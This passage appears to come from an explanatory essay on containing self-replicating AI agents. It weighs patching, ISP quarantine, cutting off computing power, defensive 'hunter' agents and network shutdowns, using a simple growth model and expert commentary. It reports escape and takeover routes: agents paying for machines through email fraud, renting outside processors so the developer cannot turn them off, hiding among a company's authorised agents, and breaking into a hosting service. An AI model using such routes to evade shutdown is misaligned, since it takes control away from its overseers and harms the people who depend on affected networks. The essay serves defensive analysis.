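The comparison is weakest for patching. Conficker's first version spread through one flaw, whereas the worm that Guan and colleagues built chose a method for each machine. If an agent can use ten different flaws equally well, patching one cuts *b* only from 0.5 to 0.45. Defenders would have to fix many kinds of weakness to slow its spread much.

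### From patches to network shutdowns

Gruetzemacher sorts responses to an AI outside human control into three classes. Class 0 measures stay within about one data centre. Class 1 measures restrict important infrastructure, such as cloud regions or networks. Class 2 measures shut down infrastructure such as electricity across a wide area. He describes spreading agents as a case where each agent may be unsophisticated but the population as a whole is hard to eradicate.

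Gruetzemacher also separates accidents from deliberate resistance by an AI. For accidents, he recommends circuit breakers, which act automatically and reset quickly, like the rules that halt stock trading after a sharp fall. If a circuit breaker fails, it should leave the system disconnected. OpenAI's automatic stop failed on 20 September and the run continued. For an AI that works against its removal, he recommends introducing stronger measures in steps, each requiring more senior approval. The measures would stay in place until someone had verified that the threat was gone.

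| Measure | Effect on the calculation | Who could order it | Main side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching and replacing credentials | Lowers *b* | Owners and software makers; governments through product rules | Faulty updates, people locked out |
| Blocking at hosts and internet providers | Lowers *b* and raises *d* | The companies, under their contracts; courts | Innocent customers lose service |
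| Denying computing power | Lowers *b* and raises *d* | Cloud companies; governments with suitable emergency powers | Unrelated work stops |
| Defensive agents | Raises *d* | Owners on their own machines; police with legal authority elsewhere | Damage, heavy traffic, another agent to control |
| Network shutdown | Pushes *b* towards zero | National governments, each in its own territory | Payments, hospitals and supplies fail |

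Patching is the mildest measure, but rushing it out everywhere is risky. In 2024 a security company's faulty update grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world (Hürriyet Daily News, *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, 2026). Replacing passwords on millions of accounts would also lock out many legitimate users. Governments can do some of this work in advance. Britain already bans easily guessed default passwords on connected devices, though the ban doesn't fix devices sold before it took effect.

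When nobody will patch an infected device, an internet provider can still block it by limiting the household to a few safe websites, as providers did with Mirai. The provider doesn't need to inspect the device. Infected households may be fairly easy to find because, as Tom's Hardware notes, moving multi-gigabyte models and running one model across several devices would create a lot of traffic. But a full quarantine could also disconnect a burglar alarm or medical monitor in the same house, so providers would need a quick way to make exceptions.

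Denying computing power could mean suspending the affected accounts or, at the extreme, turning off a whole cloud region. This works well if the copies need data-centre processors. The side effects grow quickly as the shutdown widens, because a region also hosts systems for shops, banks and public services unrelated to the agent. Gruetzemacher warns that this approach may miss copies that have moved to consumer devices, where the authorities have much less control.

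Defensive agents would search for copies and remove them. Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research organisation, examined this in 2025 among other global options for countering a rogue AI. According to Gruetzemacher, Vermeer proposed a "hunter/killer" AI to find and delete the rogue one, and "digital vermin" that would spread quickly and compete with it for computing power, though Vermeer was unsure the vermin could compete effectively. Gruetzemacher adds that the hunter would probably need as much freedom as its target. He would use both tools to eliminate an AI that people had already contained by other means.

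This approach can cause harm, as it did in 2003 when somebody released a worm called Welchia. It removed another worm, Blaster, from Windows computers and tried to install Microsoft's patch, but it generated so much traffic that it disrupted networks, including the US Navy's. A defensive agent that ran only on machines whose owners had agreed to it would be much safer, but it couldn't help with the unreachable share.

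A network shutdown would stop most copying while it lasted. Governments have done this nationally, as Egypt did in 2011 when it cut off nearly all internet access for five days. The OECD estimated that this cost at least $90 million. In the United States, a 1934 law lets the president close communications networks during a war or a threat of war, but nobody has settled how far it covers the internet. No one has the authority to order a global shutdown, and Gruetzemacher says that Vermeer considered a complete shutdown particularly difficult.

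By this calculation, a shutdown achieves little by itself. Suppose there are 10,000 copies, *b* is 0.5 and removal takes four days. If a five-day shutdown stops all copying and people keep removing copies at the usual rate, about 2,900 remain. Once the network returns, the population grows back to 10,000 within five days. Removal might also slow during the shutdown, because many clean-up tools need the network.

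Gruetzemacher insists that defenders eliminate the threat before relaxing containment, because a resisting AI might leave dormant copies that restart once conditions improve. The surest remedy is to keep the restrictions in place indefinitely or replace the affected equipment, but he thinks this is unlikely unless the damage was already close to existential.

The most extreme measures are cutting electricity over large areas or detonating a nuclear weapon at high altitude, which produces an electromagnetic pulse that can disable electronics. Vermeer examined the pulse as an option. Gruetzemacher expects Class 2 measures to disrupt medicine, food and water for perhaps billions of people, and would reserve them for a threat worse than that disruption. A population of slow copies on television boxes would be far too small a threat to justify them.

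The obvious gap in the available responses is between quarantining individual customers and cutting off whole regions or countries. Reid and colleagues observe that once agents operate on the open internet, controls depend increasingly on public infrastructure and collective action. Internet providers could fill part of the gap by agreeing on how to identify infected customers and when to quarantine them, which would cause far less disruption than a shutdown.

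### Could anyone contain them?

In 2024 METR published an analysis of what it called rogue replication, in which agents obtain money and computing power, copy themselves and evade shutdown. METR found no decisive barrier to the number of such agents becoming large, and suggested email fraud as one way they could pay for machines. The analysis predates most experiments on copying, so it is better evidence of which obstacles people had considered than of how agents behave.

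METR has more recently studied AI companies from the inside. The podcast host Wiblin reports its May 2026 conclusion that models could run small rogue deployments there, pursuing goals the company might not share. David Rein, who worked inside Anthropic to look for weaknesses that models could exploit, found several and agreed with the conclusion. But he found the models very bad at parts of the process, such as hiding secrets from the AI systems monitoring them.

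An agent on a company's own cluster has plenty of processors and thousands of legitimate programs to hide among. The company can turn off every machine there, so *u* should be close to zero, but noticing the copies is difficult. If the company can't tell them from its authorised agents, the removal time could be very long even on machines it owns.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, which he thought might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Tom's Hardware quotes him in *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet*. Amodei called this a worry about what could become possible, so he wouldn't be proved wrong just because no such botnet existed in September 2027.

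Anthropic's researchers described a slower kind of spread in October. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* (2026) quotes them describing a "digital slime mold" living on poorly secured devices, although they also considered a powerful model that breaks into data centres quickly. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that a slow network could keep growing if its devices infected enough others. This means *b* must exceed *d*. Anthropic's experiments didn't measure *d* because nobody was trying to remove the copies.

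Outside experts disagreed about how seriously to take the study. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Global News (*Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs*, 2026) that it was an interesting technical paper but contained more than a hint of "vendor exaggeration". Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver was more worried, since there might be no single place to shut such a program down. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said in Geo News (*Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down*, 2026) that the likelihood was unknown, neither zero nor guaranteed. Chris Canal, whose company tests AI models, told Engadget that he would have expected to start worrying in summer 2027, a little later than Anthropic.

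Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* that the internet is too varied to take over, with no central switch and no single operating system to compromise. This is a good argument against a swarm taking over everything, but it is less reassuring about a large partial spread, because an agent that adapts to each machine is better at crossing varied networks than an ordinary worm. IBTimes UK points out that disrupting a few widely used providers could affect banks and airlines, and Moshe Vardi of Rice University told CBS News that an attack needn't reach the whole internet to be a disaster.

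The shortage of hardware is a stronger objection. John Thickstun of Cornell University told CBS News that agents would need an enormous amount of computing power, which depends on scarce chips, and that they would need human help to get much more of it. Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 years of agents' work in total, even at 28 hours each, but the agents would work in parallel. If their number doubled every 28 hours, they would reach two million in about 24 days. The main obstacles are finding enough vulnerable devices and keeping copies on them.

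Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with AI risks, thinks an agent could get around the hardware shortage by renting. He told Hürriyet Daily News that an agent could arrange to run on an outside company's processors, leaving its original developer unable to turn it off, and could then break into more hardware or find money, perhaps in Bitcoin. The developer would lose control, as Aguirre says, but the company renting out the processors could still turn the agent off, and card companies and some currency issuers can freeze funds. Renting gets the agent more hardware but also gives more companies the power to stop it, so it helps only while none of them notices.

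Poor security is common, and spreading agents need only find enough badly protected machines. Blaming the incidents of 2026 on bad security, as some critics do, therefore gives limited comfort about containment. These critics think the incidents reveal little about extraordinary AI. Misra called the July sandboxes "extremely lax", and Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher at SentinelOne who also sits on an OpenAI risk council, described the Hugging Face break-in as negligence. They have a point about OpenAI, which missed several chances to stop the agents.

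Defenders can use AI too, and a company usually knows its own network better than an attacker does. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* quotes Bob Rudis, of the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence, who thought in 2025 that AI tools might help defenders more than attackers because defenders should have more data. He was discussing human spies using AI, but the July intrusion gives his view some support because Hugging Face used AI to detect the agents and to analyse their logs in hours instead of days.

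That advantage depends on somebody defending the machine. Hugging Face had a security team, while the owner of a $55 television box probably doesn't know that it can be infected, and its maker may never issue a patch. But the owner's internet provider can see the traffic. AI may be most useful to defenders here in helping providers identify infected households and guide the owners through the repair, because that would speed up removal on the machines that people now clean most slowly.
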